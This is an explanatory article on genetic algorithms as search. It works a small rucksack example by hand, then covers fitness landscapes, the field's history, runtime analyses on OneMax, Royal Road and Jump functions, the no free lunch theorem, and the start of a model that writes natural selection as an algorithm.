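# Genetic algorithms as search through large solution spaces, and their speed compared with natural evolution

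## How a genetic algorithm searches and how its speed can be compared with nature's

A genetic algorithm searches for good solutions to a problem using a simplified form of natural selection. A program keeps a collection of candidate solutions, scores each one, copies the better ones with changes, deletes the rest and repeats. People mostly use genetic algorithms when scoring a proposed solution is easy but calculating the best one directly is hard, as with timetables or the shape of a machine part. They are one type of evolutionary search, which includes any method that improves candidates by repeated variation and selection.

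The species alive today also came about through variation and selection, over roughly 4 billion years. A desktop computer can run thousands of generations of a small genetic algorithm in a minute. Whether computers could do in hours what took nature billions of years depends a good deal on what one counts as speed.

### One generation by hand

Suppose a hiker can carry 10 kg and has six items to choose from:

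| Item | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight (kg) | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Value | 9 | 6 | 10 | 3 | 2 | 11 |

The programmer first needs an encoding, a way of writing candidates so that a program can copy and alter them. The rucksack can be encoded as six binary digits, one for each item from A to F, with 1 meaning that the hiker packs the item and 0 that the hiker leaves it at home. This string is the genotype, the encoded form of a candidate, and the packed rucksack it describes is the phenotype. In another example, from *Computational Evolution* by the computer scientist Mark Humphrys, the genotype is a list of numerical weights and the phenotype is a neural network with those weights. All the candidates that an encoding can express make up the solution space, which for the rucksack holds 64 strings.

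A fitness function then turns each candidate into a score. Here the score is the total value of the packed items, or zero if they weigh more than 10 kg. One scoring of one candidate is one evaluation. The algorithm starts from a population of random strings, say these four:

| String | Items | Weight (kg) | Score | Chance at each draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100010 | A, E | 5 | 11 | 33% |
| 001100 | C, D | 7 | 13 | 39% |
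| 010100 | B, D | 5 | 9 | 27% |
| 011001 | B, C, F | 14 | 0 | 0% |

The program then selects parents. In one common scheme, it draws them at random, with chances proportional to their scores. Suppose that four draws produce 100010 twice and 001100 and 010100 once each. The program pairs them up and applies crossover, cutting both parents in a pair at the same random point and swapping the tails. Mutation then flips each digit with some small probability. In this round, it flips only the fifth digit of the child 110100.

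| Parents | Cut after | Children | After mutation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100010 and 001100 | digit 4 | 100000 | 100000 | 9 |
| | | 001110 | 001110 | 15 |
| 100010 and 010100 | digit 1 | 110100 | 110110 | 20 |
| | | 000010 | 000010 | 2 |

The mean score has risen from 8.25 to 11.5 and the best score from 13 to 20. Most of the gain in the mean came from selection, since the four parents (counting 100010 twice) already average 11. Crossover didn't change the mean, because it only moved items from one rucksack to another and no child went over the weight limit. But it did spread the scores out, turning an 11 and a 9 into an 18 and a 2, which gives the next round larger differences to select on. Mutation added the remaining half point. The four children now replace the four old strings, and the loop repeats until some score is good enough or the allotted computing time runs out.

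### Large spaces and rugged landscapes

A program can score 64 candidates one by one, so a problem that small doesn't need a genetic algorithm. But each extra yes-or-no choice doubles the number of candidates, so n choices give 2^n candidates. Twenty choices give about a million. A hundred give about 1.3 × 10^30, and a computer that scored a billion candidates per second would need about 40 trillion years to score them all.

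Each choice also adds a dimension. With two choices, the candidates are the corners of a square, and with three, the corners of a cube. With six, they are the corners of a six-dimensional cube, where each string has six neighbours that differ from it in one digit. The American geneticist Sewall Wright drew figures of this kind for genes in 1932. Pigliucci (2008) recounts in *Sewall Wright's adaptive landscapes* that the largest showed 32 gene combinations, each one step from five others and two steps from ten. Wright estimated that a real species would need about 9,000 dimensions, and that its possible gene combinations outnumber the particles in the universe by orders of magnitude. A population can only ever occupy a tiny part of such a space.

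A fitness landscape is a search space in which every point has a fitness and it is clear which points are neighbours. Wright pictured it as a contour map with peaks and valleys, and most people still do. Pigliucci objects that genotypes cannot be laid out side by side on a flat sheet, and that the picture led biologists to worry about valleys that may not exist in thousands of dimensions. The picture is still useful for small cases, provided one remembers that the program has no such map. Humphrys calls the search "blind" because the program measures the height of only the points it tries and has no slope to follow uphill. It is not guaranteed to find the highest peak unless it tries every point.

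The string 110110, which scores 20, is a local optimum, meaning that it is better than all its neighbours but not the best in the space. It fills the rucksack to exactly 10 kg, so adding an item drops the score to zero, and removing one drops it to 18 or less. The best string is 101010 (items A, C and E), which scores 21. Getting there from 110110 one digit at a time means taking out B and D before C will fit, which lowers the score to 11 on the way. The string with that score, 100010, was in the starting population, but the algorithm has just deleted it, even though one flip would have turned it into the best solution. Genetic algorithms keep a population with some mediocre members, rather than following the single best string, because the current best may not lead to the best solution.

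Wright thought local optima were a central problem, because selection takes a species to the nearest peak, which may not be the highest. He proposed that a species can reach a higher one by splitting into small local groups, which drift by chance until selection starts to move one of them toward a better peak. Biologists still dispute how often that happens. The British statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher doubted that the problem was serious at all, since with enough dimensions there may always be some direction that leads upward, particularly when the environment keeps changing the landscape.

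Laboratories can now measure small landscapes directly, and the results partly support both men. Papkou and colleagues (2023), in *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*, edited a nine-letter stretch of a bacterial gene into more than 260,000 versions, nearly every possible sequence, and measured how well each fared against an antibiotic. They found 514 peaks, but many steadily rising paths led to the highest ones. *The highly rugged yet navigable regulatory landscape of the bacterial transcription factor TetR* covers 17,765 variants of a DNA site to which a gene-silencing protein binds. Of these, 2,092 (12%) were peaks, and all but 58 of those peaks silenced the gene less well than the natural sequence. Poor peaks are common, then, but they need not block the way to good ones. Li, Majic and Westmann (2026), in *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*,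 draw much the same conclusion from the wider literature. These landscapes cover only a few DNA letters, though, so the results may not hold for a whole genome.

### Origins of the field

The idea of evolutionary search is about as old as the digital computer. Alan Turing wrote of "genetic or evolutionary search" in a 1948 report, which the director of his laboratory dismissed as a schoolboy essay. According to Taylor, Dorin and Korb (2015), in *Digital Genesis*, Nils Aall Barricelli ran the first substantial experiments at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton between 1953 and 1956. Barricelli filled a row of cells with states that changed according to the states of other cells nearby, and watched self-copying patterns form, exchange material and become parasites on one another. He wanted to reproduce evolution, whereas the field focused mainly on using it to solve practical problems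 in the decades that followed. In Germany in the 1960s, Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel randomly adjusted the angles of a jointed plate in a wind tunnel and rejected every change that made the shape worse. *Modellierung und Simulation der Dynamik von Fussgängerströmen* (2026) describes this experiment as the first evolution strategy. It worked with one candidate at a time and had no crossover. *A History of Metaheuristics* (2017) dates the true start of the field to John Holland's 1975 book and credits Holland with being the first to see the importance of both populations and crossover. That may be a little generous, since Hans Bremermann had run computer tests on "optimization by evolution and recombination" by 1962, as *Intelligent Computing* (2022) notes. Holland also supplied the name "genetic algorithm" and an early theory of why it works. According to Eiben and Schoenauer, in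 *Evolutionary Computing*, the American and German schools developed separately for about 15 years and merged into one field only in the early 1990s.

### What the two sciences share

Population genetics, the mathematical study of how gene frequencies change, was already decades old when the first genetic algorithms ran. In *Can quantitative and population genetics help us understand evolutionary computation?*, a paper for the computing conference GECCO, Barton and Paixao (2013) found that population genetics and evolutionary computation had developed largely separately, although both worked on the same questions.

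Biologists and users of genetic algorithms both write a genotype as a linear sequence. A string of 0s and 1s usually works for DNA too, because a given site seldom has more than two variants in a population. Selection, mutation, recombination (called crossover in genetic algorithms) and random sampling act in both natural and simulated evolution. Nobody knows in advance how genotype maps to phenotype in either, so the only way to find out what a genotype does is to rear the organism or run the computation, and both take a lot of resources.

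Readers of both literatures are most likely to be confused by the word "fitness". In computing it usually means the quantity that the programmer wants to maximise, such as the value of the rucksack. In population genetics it means the expected number of offspring, and a cow's milk yield is only one of the things that may affect it. Nature has no score separate from reproduction. A programmer can also use rules not found in biology, such as keeping the best candidate alive for ever, breeding from five parents at once, or changing the mutation rate halfway through. Programmers ask which scheme works best, whereas biologists, according to Barton and Paixao, ask what actually evolves, which in extreme cases can be something that drives the species extinct, and they distrust any suggestion that evolution is optimal.

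Paixão, Badkobeh and colleagues (2015), in *Toward a unifying framework for evolutionary processes*, point out that population geneticists have mostly analysed the simplest fitness landscapes, while computer scientists prove results about whole classes of fitness functions, some of them very complicated. So a theorem from one field often does not answer the questions researchers in the other study, even when the underlying process is the same.

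### Five measures of speed

Clock time is the obvious measure of speed, and Barton and Paixao use it when they ask whether the present complexity of life needed 4,000 million years, or whether 400 million or even 40 million would have been enough. But clock time depends on both how well a process searches and how fast its machinery runs, so a faster chip shortens the time without improving the search.

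Counting generations removes the effect of lifespan, so one can compare bacteria with elephants, but it treats a generation of ten candidates the same as a generation of ten billion. Counting evaluations corrects for that. The number of evaluations is the number of candidates scored in a program, or roughly the number of organisms born in nature. A single life is a noisy test, though, because a well-adapted animal may still die young by accident.

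One process can easily be faster than another in generations per hour but slower in evaluations per hour. Suppose a flask holds a steady 100 million bacteria, all dividing every half hour, and a program runs a population of 100 through one generation a second. In an hour the program completes 3,600 generations and the flask 2, so the program is 1,800 times faster by that measure. But the flask tests 200 million individuals in that hour, more than 500 times as many as the program's 360,000.

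Barton and Paixao fix the total number of individuals in a breeding programme, C, and ask how best to divide them among generations. More individuals per generation allow stricter selection and preserve variation for longer, but leave fewer generations. For a trait affected by many genes whose effects add up, and with no new mutations, the best population size and the largest possible improvement both grow with the square root of C. If the population size stays constant, the best size is about 1.2√C, with the top 27% breeding each time. With 1,600 individuals, that gives about 33 generations of 49 and moves the trait's average by about 23 of the original standard deviations. Letting the population shrink on a suitable schedule raises that to about 35. Either way, doubling the improvement takes four times as many individuals. Their simulations matched the constant-size formula well for populations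 up to about 50 but fell below it in larger ones, where selection itself uses up the variation.

Bits of information measure what a search achieves, unlike the earlier measures, which count its effort. Each bit stands for a halving of the possibilities. Singling out one of the hiker's 64 strings takes 6 bits, and reaching a score of 20 or more, which only three strings do, takes about 4.4. The geneticist Motoo Kimura estimated in 1961 that selection had accumulated around 10^8 bits since the Cambrian began some 540 million years ago, or about one bit every five years. This estimate is for a line of descent and gives little indication of how many organisms lived and died along the way.

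The last measure is the number of computer operations, usually counted in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic step on numbers with a decimal point. Scoring a rucksack takes a handful of additions, while scoring a design for an aircraft wing may take trillions of operations, and counting only evaluations would hide this difference. Any FLOP figure for natural evolution is an estimate of the computation needed to simulate it, and can shift by many orders of magnitude depending on whether the simulation has to include every molecule or only the animal's behaviour.

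## Strings of bits: where selection beats random guessing and where it fails

The hiker's rucksack had only 64 possible packings. Mathematicians study how evolutionary search performs in spaces too large to check by using artificial problems on strings of bits, which are simple enough that they can calculate how many evaluations a search will need. Although nobody needs a genetic algorithm to solve these problems, Carvalho Pinto and Doerr (2018), in *Towards a More Practice-Aware Runtime Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms*, defend studying them, partly because they show how an algorithm behaves on the easier parts of a hard problem.

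### OneMax and the (1+1) EA

In OneMax, the fitness of a string of n bits is the number of ones it contains. The best string is obviously all ones, but the algorithm has no access to that fact and receives only scores. The simplest evolutionary algorithm for the job is the (1+1) EA, where EA stands for "evolutionary algorithm" and the two ones stand for one parent and one child. It has no crossover and works as follows:

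1. Choose a string at random and score it.
2. Copy it, flipping each bit with probability 1/n, independently of the others.
3. Score the copy. Keep it in place of the original if it is no worse, and otherwise discard it.
4. Return to step 2.

Suppose i bits are still wrong. One way to improve the string is to flip a single wrong bit and leave the other n − 1 bits alone. For any particular wrong bit, the chance of that is 1/n × (1 − 1/n)^(n−1). The second factor is at least 1/e, or about 0.37, where e ≈ 2.718 is the base of natural logarithms. So the chance of fixing a particular wrong bit this way is at least 1/(e·n), and the chance of fixing any one of the i wrong bits is at least i/(e·n).

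An event with probability p takes 1/p attempts on average, so the next improvement takes at most e·n/i evaluations. The algorithm never accepts a worse string, which means that it goes through this wait at most once for each value of i from n down to 1. The expected total is therefore at most

e·n/n + e·n/(n − 1) + … + e·n/1 = e·n·(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) = e·n·H(n)

where H(n), the n-th harmonic number, grows about as fast as the natural logarithm of n. For n = 100, H(n) is about 5.19 and the bound is about 1,410 evaluations. Random guessing needs about 10^30 on average. Doubling the string to 200 bits squares the number of candidates but only raises the bound to about 3,200.

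The algorithm spends most of its time on the last few bits. With 50 bits wrong out of 100, an improvement takes at most five or six evaluations on average, but the last wrong bit takes about 270. The bound is somewhat too high, because a random string starts with about half its bits right and a copy can correct two at once. A more exact formula that Carvalho Pinto and Doerr quote gives about 1,069 evaluations for n = 100. When they ran the algorithm 100 times with n = 500, it needed 7,569 evaluations on average, compared with about 7,510 from the formula. Around 37% of those evaluations were wasted on copies in which no bit had flipped. A sensible program would skip these copies, and with n = 4,000 this alone cut the average by 36%.

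OneMax remains easy even if some bits count more than others. Witt (2018), in *Tight Bounds on the Optimization Time of the (1+1) EA*, proved that the expected time is e·n·ln n plus a term proportional to n for all linear functions, in which each bit has its own weight and the score is the sum of the weights of the ones. The value of the hiker's rucksack would be a linear function if there were no weight limit. The result holds even when the first bit outweighs all the others together, so that the algorithm will accept a copy that gains this bit and loses every other.

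Witt also proved that 1/n is the best mutation rate for all these functions when n is large. Tripling it makes the search take about two and a half times as long. No algorithm that creates new strings only by flipping bits independently can do noticeably better than the (1+1) EA here, however large its population, so any real benefit from a population has to come on harder functions. The (1+1) EA has an advantage over nature because it never loses an improvement. A fitter variant in a natural population can die out by chance, so natural selection has a different run time on OneMax.

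### Dawkins's weasel

Many people know OneMax from the "weasel" program in Richard Dawkins's 1986 book *The Blind Watchmaker*. The target is a line from *Hamlet*, METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL, which has 28 characters. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 10^40 strings of that length. Dawkins's program started from a random string, made many copies with occasional errors, kept the copy closest to the target and repeated. He reported runs that reached the target in 43, 64 and 41 generations. He did not give the number of copies per generation, so the number of evaluations is unknown, but with 100 copies it would have been a few thousand per run.

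Carvalho Pinto and Doerr point out that the (1+1) EA behaves identically for any target string of bits, as long as the score is the number of matching bits. The weasel is the same problem with a larger alphabet. If a mutation replaces a wrong character with one of the 26 others at random, it has a 1 in 26 chance of picking the right one, so the bound becomes 26 × e × 28 × H(28), or about 7,800 evaluations.

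Dawkins's program shows, as he intended, how much cumulative selection differs from pure chance. As he acknowledged, it is misleading because it has a distant target, while evolution has no long-term goal. It also gives credit for every correct letter, whatever the other 27 characters are, so there is always a small step that improves the score. If only complete words earned credit, the program would have to find the eight letters of METHINKS by chance, and a random guess has about 1 chance in 280 billion of being right. Critics of evolution often argue that biology is more like this second case. The weasel program can't settle that, because Dawkins chose a fitness function that rewards each correct letter.

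### The schema theorem and building blocks

John Holland thought that genetic algorithms could deal with parts that work only in combination. His theory is about schemas, templates with some positions fixed and the rest free. If # marks a free position, the schema 1###1# covers every rucksack that contains items A and E. The order of a schema, o, is its number of fixed positions, here 2. Its defining length, δ, is the distance between the first and last fixed positions, here 4.

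Holland's schema theorem gives a lower limit on the expected number of strings that will match a schema H in the next generation. It assumes that the program selects parents in proportion to fitness and cuts them at one random point:

E[m(H, t + 1)] ≥ m(H, t) × f(H, t)/F(t) × [1 − p_c·δ/(ℓ − 1)] × (1 − p_m)^o

Here m(H, t) is the number of strings that match H in generation t, f(H, t) is their mean fitness, and F(t) is the mean fitness of the whole population. ℓ is the length of the strings, p_c is the probability that a pair of parents undergoes crossover, and p_m is the probability that mutation flips a given bit. The first fraction is the effect of selection. The other two factors are the chances that the schema survives crossover and mutation, respectively.

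The four starting rucksacks in the worked example have a mean score of 8.25. Every pair undergoes crossover, and the mutation rate is 5%. One string, 001100, matches ##11## (items C and D), and another, 100010, matches 1###1#.

| Schema | Score of its string | Selection | Surviving crossover | Surviving mutation | Expected copies, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ##11## | 13 | 1.58 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.14 |
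| 1###1# | 11 | 1.33 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.24 |

Both strings score above average, but C and D are neighbours in the string, so only one of the five possible cuts separates them, while four separate A from E. This difference comes only from the order in which the programmer listed the items. The choice of encoding therefore partly determines which combinations can spread under one-point crossover.

The theorem covers only one generation, and the numbers in it change between generations, so it doesn't establish the common textbook summary that short schemas with above-average fitness increase exponentially. In the worked example, the mean score rose to 11.5 after one round, and the only string that still matched ##11## was 001110, with a score of 15. Putting those values into the formula gives 0.94 expected copies, so the theorem no longer guarantees any growth. The theorem also includes only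 how often crossover destroys a schema, not how often it assembles a good one.

According to Mitchell, Holland and Forrest, in *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, the building-block hypothesis holds that a genetic algorithm works well when short, low-order schemas of high fitness can combine into larger schemas of even higher fitness. Holland had another reason for optimism, which he called implicit parallelism. Every six-bit string matches 64 schemas, so each evaluation gives a little evidence about all 64 at once. None of this follows from the schema theorem, so it needed to be tested.

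### The Royal Road experiments

Melanie Mitchell, Stephanie Forrest and Holland designed a function, R1, that should have suited the genetic algorithm perfectly. It divides a string of 64 bits into eight blocks of eight. A block of eight ones adds 8 to the score, and any other block adds nothing, even if seven of its bits are ones. They expected crossover to combine finished blocks from different strings, which would give the algorithm a "royal road" to the optimum. They expected hill climbers, which improve a single string by small changes, to do badly.

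They tried three hill climbers. One scored every single-bit change to its string and took the best, one took the first improvement it found, and both started again from a new random string if nothing helped. The third, random-mutation hill climbing, flipped one random bit and kept the result if it was no worse, which makes it a close relative of the (1+1) EA. Mitchell and colleagues ran each method 200 times:

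| Method | Mean evaluations to reach the optimum of R1 |
|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 61,334 |
| Random-mutation hill climbing | 6,179 |
| The other two hill climbers | never within 256,000 |

So random-mutation hill climbing, which has no population and no crossover, beat the genetic algorithm by a factor of ten. The other two hill climbers failed because they rejected changes that left the score the same, as nearly all changes to a random string do on R1. Random-mutation hill climbing accepts such changes, so it can keep altering the string until it happens to complete a block.

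The expected time for this wandering is easy to calculate. Completing one block of K bits takes slightly more than 2^K evaluations, or 301 for K = 8. Later blocks take longer, since the program wastes any mutation that falls in a finished block. The waits add up to the harmonic number again, and for N blocks the total is about 2^K × N × H(N). With the more exact figure of 301, the formula predicts 6,549 evaluations for R1, close to the measured 6,179. The cost is exponential in the length of a block but not in the length of the string, as one can see by dividing the same 64 bits in different ways:

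| Bits per block | Number of blocks | Approximate evaluations, 2^K × N × H(N) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 900 |
| 8 | 8 | 5,600 |
| 16 | 4 | 550,000 |
| 32 | 2 | 1.3 × 10^10 |
| 64 | 1 | 1.8 × 10^19 |

In the last row, no partial success earns any credit, and the search is no better than random guessing.

Mitchell and colleagues attribute much of the genetic algorithm's slowness to hitchhiking, an effect also known from natural populations. Suppose one string is the first to complete its third block. It scores much higher than the rest, so within a few generations most of the population descends from it and has also inherited its wrong bits in the other blocks, especially the nearby ones. In those regions, nearly all the strings are now copies of one string, so crossover between them achieves nothing, and the program has lost the independent samples that implicit parallelism depends on.

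An idealised genetic algorithm that avoids these problems draws a fresh random string each time, detects any finished block in it and splices that block straight into a saved string. It needs only about 2^K × H(N) evaluations, or roughly 700 for R1, which makes it N times as fast as the hill climber. It can't be used in practice because the correct blocks must be known in advance, but it shows that recombining blocks can save time in principle.

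They then designed R4 to get closer to the ideal. It has 128 bits and 16 blocks, and each higher level of assembly adds only a small amount to the score. These weaker rewards slow the takeover by any one string and so reduce hitchhiking. This time the genetic algorithm reached the second and third levels much faster than the hill climber, and it reached the third about twice as often. Neither reached the fourth and last level within a million evaluations. They called these results preliminary, and they had adjusted the landscape to suit the algorithm, so R4 is weak evidence about how genetic algorithms perform on problems not designed for them.

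The Royal Road experiments refuted the inference that a genetic algorithm will be good at a problem because the problem has building blocks. Many people have read the result as a refutation of the building-block hypothesis itself, which goes a bit too far, since the idealised algorithm works exactly as the hypothesis describes. Mitchell and Forrest, in *Fitness Landscapes*, conclude that "it is not enough to invoke the Building-Block Hypothesis" to explain which landscapes suit a genetic algorithm. Whether crossover helps depends on whether the population stays varied, which the hypothesis does not cover. Still, although the genetic algorithm lost to the hill climber by a factor of ten, it beat random guessing by a factor of about 3 × 10^14.

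### Jumping across a valley

On R1, a half-finished block does no harm. In the rucksack example, it took three changes to get from the local optimum to the best string, and the half-finished versions scored lower. The Jump function isolates this difficulty. It has a parameter k, the width of the gap, and it scores a string x with |x| ones as follows:

- |x| + k, if |x| = n or |x| ≤ n − k
- n − |x|, otherwise

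With n = 10 and k = 3, the score rises from 3 for a string of all zeros to 10 for a string with seven ones. It then drops to 2 for eight ones and 1 for nine, and rises to 13 for ten. Below the gap, the score increases with each additional one, as in OneMax, so a search quickly reaches the strings with exactly n − k ones, all of which are local optima. *Lasting Diversity and Superior Runtime Guarantees for the (μ+1) Genetic Algorithm* (2023) calls this set the plateau.

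From the plateau, the (1+1) EA has to flip the k wrong bits in one step and leave the rest alone. The chance of that is (1/n)^k × (1 − 1/n)^(n−k), so the wait is of the order of n^k evaluations. For a string of 100 bits:

| Bits that must change together | Expected evaluations by mutation alone |
|---|---|
| 2 | 27,000 |
| 3 | 2.7 million |
| 5 | 2.6 × 10^10 |
| 10 | 2.5 × 10^20 |

A larger population doesn't help as long as mutation is the only source of new strings. According to *An Exponential Lower Bound for the Runtime of the cGA* (2019), the same n^k limit applies to the whole family of classic mutation-only algorithms. With k = 5, flipping each bit with a probability of 5% instead of 1% shortens the jump from 26 billion evaluations to about 420 million, but for any fixed k the time still grows as n^k.

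Crossover can get round this. Suppose two strings on the plateau each have k zeros, with none in the same position. They differ in 2k positions, and in each of these one parent has a one. In uniform crossover, the child takes each bit from either parent at random, so it receives all 2k ones with probability (1/2)^(2k), or 4^−k. For k = 5, that is 1 in 1,024. If mutation follows, about 1 in 2,800 children will be all ones afterwards. The length of the string has almost no effect on these odds.

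The hard part is getting two such parents, because the strings on the plateau, as with hitchhiking, tend to be close relatives with their zeros in the same places. Thomas Jansen and Ingo Wegener published the first proof that crossover helps on Jump in 1999. Opris, Lengler and Sudholt (2024), in *A Tight O(4^k/p_c) Runtime Bound for a (μ+1) GA on Jump_k*, explain that this proof held only if the program used crossover in about one step in k·n or fewer, or once in 500 steps for n = 100 and k = 5. With so little crossover, mutation has time to scatter the zeros first. In practice, genetic algorithms use crossover much more often. For the ordinary algorithm with frequent crossover, the best proven bound is of the order of n^(k−1), which saves only one factor of n, although experiments suggest that the true time is much shorter.

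Opris and colleagues closed much of this gap for a slightly modified algorithm, in which each pair of parents has several children and only the best can enter the population. They proved that the population spreads over the plateau until a constant fraction of crossovers involve parents with no zeros in common. The time then depends on k mainly through 4^k. Their proof still requires crossover to become rarer as k grows and the population to contain at least on the order of k·n strings.

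In *Parent Selection Mechanisms in Elitist Crossover-Based Algorithms*, Opris and Antipov (2026) proved a bound of the order of k·4^k·n·log n for a program that favours the two most different strings in the population as parents. The proof shows that crossover increases diversity under this scheme, although most researchers had assumed that it reduces diversity because the children of two strings lie between them. Mutation occasionally creates a pair of strings that are further apart than any other pair in the population. Without crossover, this pair would soon lose a member, because the program keeps deleting strings at random from the plateau. But crossing the pair often produces a child that is equally far from a third string. Pairs at the record distance accumulate until a few deletions no longer matter, and the population can then keep that distance until mutation widens it again.

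The second paper, *Asymptotical Analysis of the (1+(λ,λ)) GA Escape Time from Local Optima* (2026), analyzes an algorithm that makes several heavily mutated copies of one string and crosses the best copy with the original. In the bound on its escape time, the exponent of n is (k + 1)/2, about half the exponent for mutation alone.

All these bounds leave out constant factors, so they are more useful for comparing growth than for predicting times. For k = 5, the effect of doubling the length of the string is:

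| Method | Bound, as a function of n | Increase when n doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Mutation alone | n^5 | 32 times |
| Ordinary genetic algorithm, frequent crossover | n^4 | 16 times |
| Heavy mutation, then crossover with the original | n^3 | 8 times |
| Crossover of the most distant parents | n·log n | a little over 2 times |

The missing constants can be very large. For n = 100 and k = 5, the proof by Opris and Antipov requires a population of about 750,000 strings. A real program could probably manage with far fewer, but the theorem does not guarantee it. The proof also covers only Jump, which is unusually well suited to crossover because any two plateau strings with no zero in the same position contain between them every bit of the best string. Opris and Antipov are optimistic that the same process occurs on other landscapes. But if two good solutions work for unrelated reasons, a mixture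 of their bits may well be worse than either.

Crossover helps only slightly on OneMax, which has no gap to cross. Carvalho Pinto and Doerr tested a genetic algorithm with a population of two on strings of 2,500 bits. It needed 17,703 evaluations on average, compared with 19,192 for a hill climber that flips one bit at a time.

### No free lunch

So far the ranking of algorithms has changed with the landscape. David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997 that, in a certain sense, it has to. Let X be a finite set of candidates and Y a finite set of possible scores, and consider every function f that assigns a score in Y to each candidate in X. Let a₁ and a₂ be any two search algorithms that never score the same candidate twice. Then for every number of evaluations m and every sequence d of m scores,

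Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₂)

where P(d | f, m, a) is the probability that algorithm a sees exactly the scores d in its first m evaluations of f, and the sum runs over all the functions. Averaged over all functions with equal weight, then, the two algorithms have the same chance of seeing any given sequence of scores. It follows that they also take the same average time to find the best one. This applies to a genetic algorithm, to random guessing without repeats, and even to a perverse hill climber that always moves towards the lowest score.

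Strings of two bits show why. There are four such strings, and if each can score 0 or 1, there are 16 possible functions. Suppose an algorithm has scored three of the strings. Exactly two of the 16 functions fit those scores, and one gives the fourth string a 0 while the other gives it a 1, so the three known scores don't help predict the fourth. The same holds at every earlier stage and for sets of any size, because the full collection of functions contains every possible continuation equally often.

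The usual reply to Wolpert and Macready's theorem is that real problems are not drawn uniformly from all possible functions. Wolpert and Macready did not claim that they were; they took the theorem to mean that an algorithm has to match the structure of its problem. Counting the possible functions supports this reply. For strings of 100 bits and scores from 0 to 100, there are 101^(2^100) functions, which is about 2 to the power of 8 × 10^30. At most about 2^80,000 of them can come from a scoring program that fits in 10 kilobytes. Almost every function in the theorem's average is a table of random numbers that can't be described in less space than the table itself. Nobody could store such a table or would want to optimise it.

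Reassigning OneMax's scores to the strings at random produces a function of this sort. The number of strings with each score stays the same, but a string with 90 points is no longer next to strings with 89 and 91, and the (1+1) EA loses its whole advantage over guessing. The no free lunch theorem also holds for the set of all such reshufflings of OneMax. The algorithm beats guessing on the original OneMax because similar strings have similar scores.

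This reply removes an objection to evolutionary search but gives no reason to use it. A problem can have plenty of structure that a genetic algorithm can't use. For example, mutation alone can't use the structure in Jump, and crossover couldn't use the structure in R1.

### What makes a huge space searchable

The argument for OneMax extends to a much wider class of landscapes. Suppose that every string except the best has at least one better string within k changes of it, and that the scores take L different values. Each improvement then takes at most about e·n^k evaluations, so the (1+1) EA needs at most about L × e·n^k. The number of candidates, 2^n, doesn't appear in this formula, so a very large space can still be easy to search if k is 1 or 2 and L is not too large.

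A single peak therefore doesn't guarantee that selection beats guessing. A landscape can have one peak whose only upward path winds through an exponential number of strings, and a search that follows this path will take about as long as guessing. The formula is also a poor estimate in some cases. Some of the linear functions that Witt analysed have 2^n different scores, but the (1+1) EA solves them about as fast as it solves OneMax, because every bit can improve the score independently of the others.

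The number of evaluations a search needs depends most on how many bits must change together, but it also depends heavily on what happens to candidates with only some of the changes. On R1, random-mutation hill climbing needs about 2,400 evaluations to find the last of the eight blocks, because incomplete versions of the block don't lower fitness and the search can drift through them. On a Jump function with the same 64 bits and a gap of eight, the (1+1) EA needs about 7 × 10^14, because it rejects every incomplete version. Crossover can reduce that number enormously, but only if the population contains strings that are good in different ways and whose good parts still work when combined.

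## Natural selection written as an algorithm

Unlike the (1+1) EA, a natural population loses most improvements by chance. In *First Steps Towards a Runtime Comparison of Natural and Artificial Evolution*, Paixão, Sudholt and colleagues (2015) wrote this less reliable selection as an algorithm and calculated how long it takes to solve problems whose solutions are strings of bits. Their model makes it possible to separate the number of steps evolution's search needs from the time each step takes.

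### One genotype at a time

The model applies when mutations are rare and selection is strong compared with chance. *Evolutionary accessibility in tunably rugged fitness landscapes* (2012) gives the conditions as Nμ ≪ 1 and Ns ≫ 1, where N is the number of individuals, μ is the mutation rate per genotype and s is the relative advantage or disadvantage of a mutant. Under these conditions, a new mutation usually either takes over the population or disappears before another one matters. All the individuals carry the same genotype most of the time, so a single string can represent the whole population. Biologists call this the strong-selection weak-mutation regime, or SSWM. As an algorithm, it works as follows:

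1. Choose a string at random.
2. Copy it with a mutation, and let Δf be the copy's score minus the original's.
3. Replace the original with the copy with probability p_fix(Δf), and otherwise discard the copy.
4. Return to step 2.

The only change from the (1+1) EA is the rule for accepting a copy:

p_fix(Δf) = (1 − e^(−2βΔf)) / (1 − e^(−2NβΔf))

This is the fixation probability, which Motoo Kimura derived in 1962. It is the chance that a variant carried by one individual out of N eventually spreads to all of them. The selection strength β converts points of score into reproductive advantage, so with β = 0.01 each extra point gives about 1% more offspring. If Δf is zero, the formula becomes 0/0, and its limit is 1/N. With β = 0.01, the chances are:

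| Change in score | N = 100 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| +10 | 1 in 5.5 | 1 in 5.5 |
| +1 | 1 in 44 | 1 in 50 |
| 0 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| −1 | 1 in 316 | 1 in 24 billion |

A larger population hardly changes a beneficial mutation's chance of spreading, because the mutation is most likely to die out in the first few generations, when only a handful of individuals carry it. But a larger population makes a harmful mutation far less likely to spread. A beneficial mutation is e^(2(N − 1)βΔf) times as likely to spread as a harmful one of the same size, and this ratio grows exponentially with the population size N.

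Each pass through the loop is one new mutation, and many generations may go by between passes. *Predicting bacterial promoter function and evolution from random sequences* uses a version of the same formula to simulate how random stretches of DNA turn into promoters, the sites where a cell starts reading a gene. Because each step is a mutation rather than a generation, it measures time in units of 1/μ, where μ is the mutation rate.

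### How large a population has to be

On OneMax, where the score is the number of ones, progress is hardest when only one bit is still wrong. A random one-bit change has a 1 in n chance of correcting it and otherwise breaks a correct bit. The population therefore moves towards the best string on average only if a change that gains a point is roughly n times as likely to spread as one that loses a point. By the ratio above, 2(N − 1)β must exceed about ln n.

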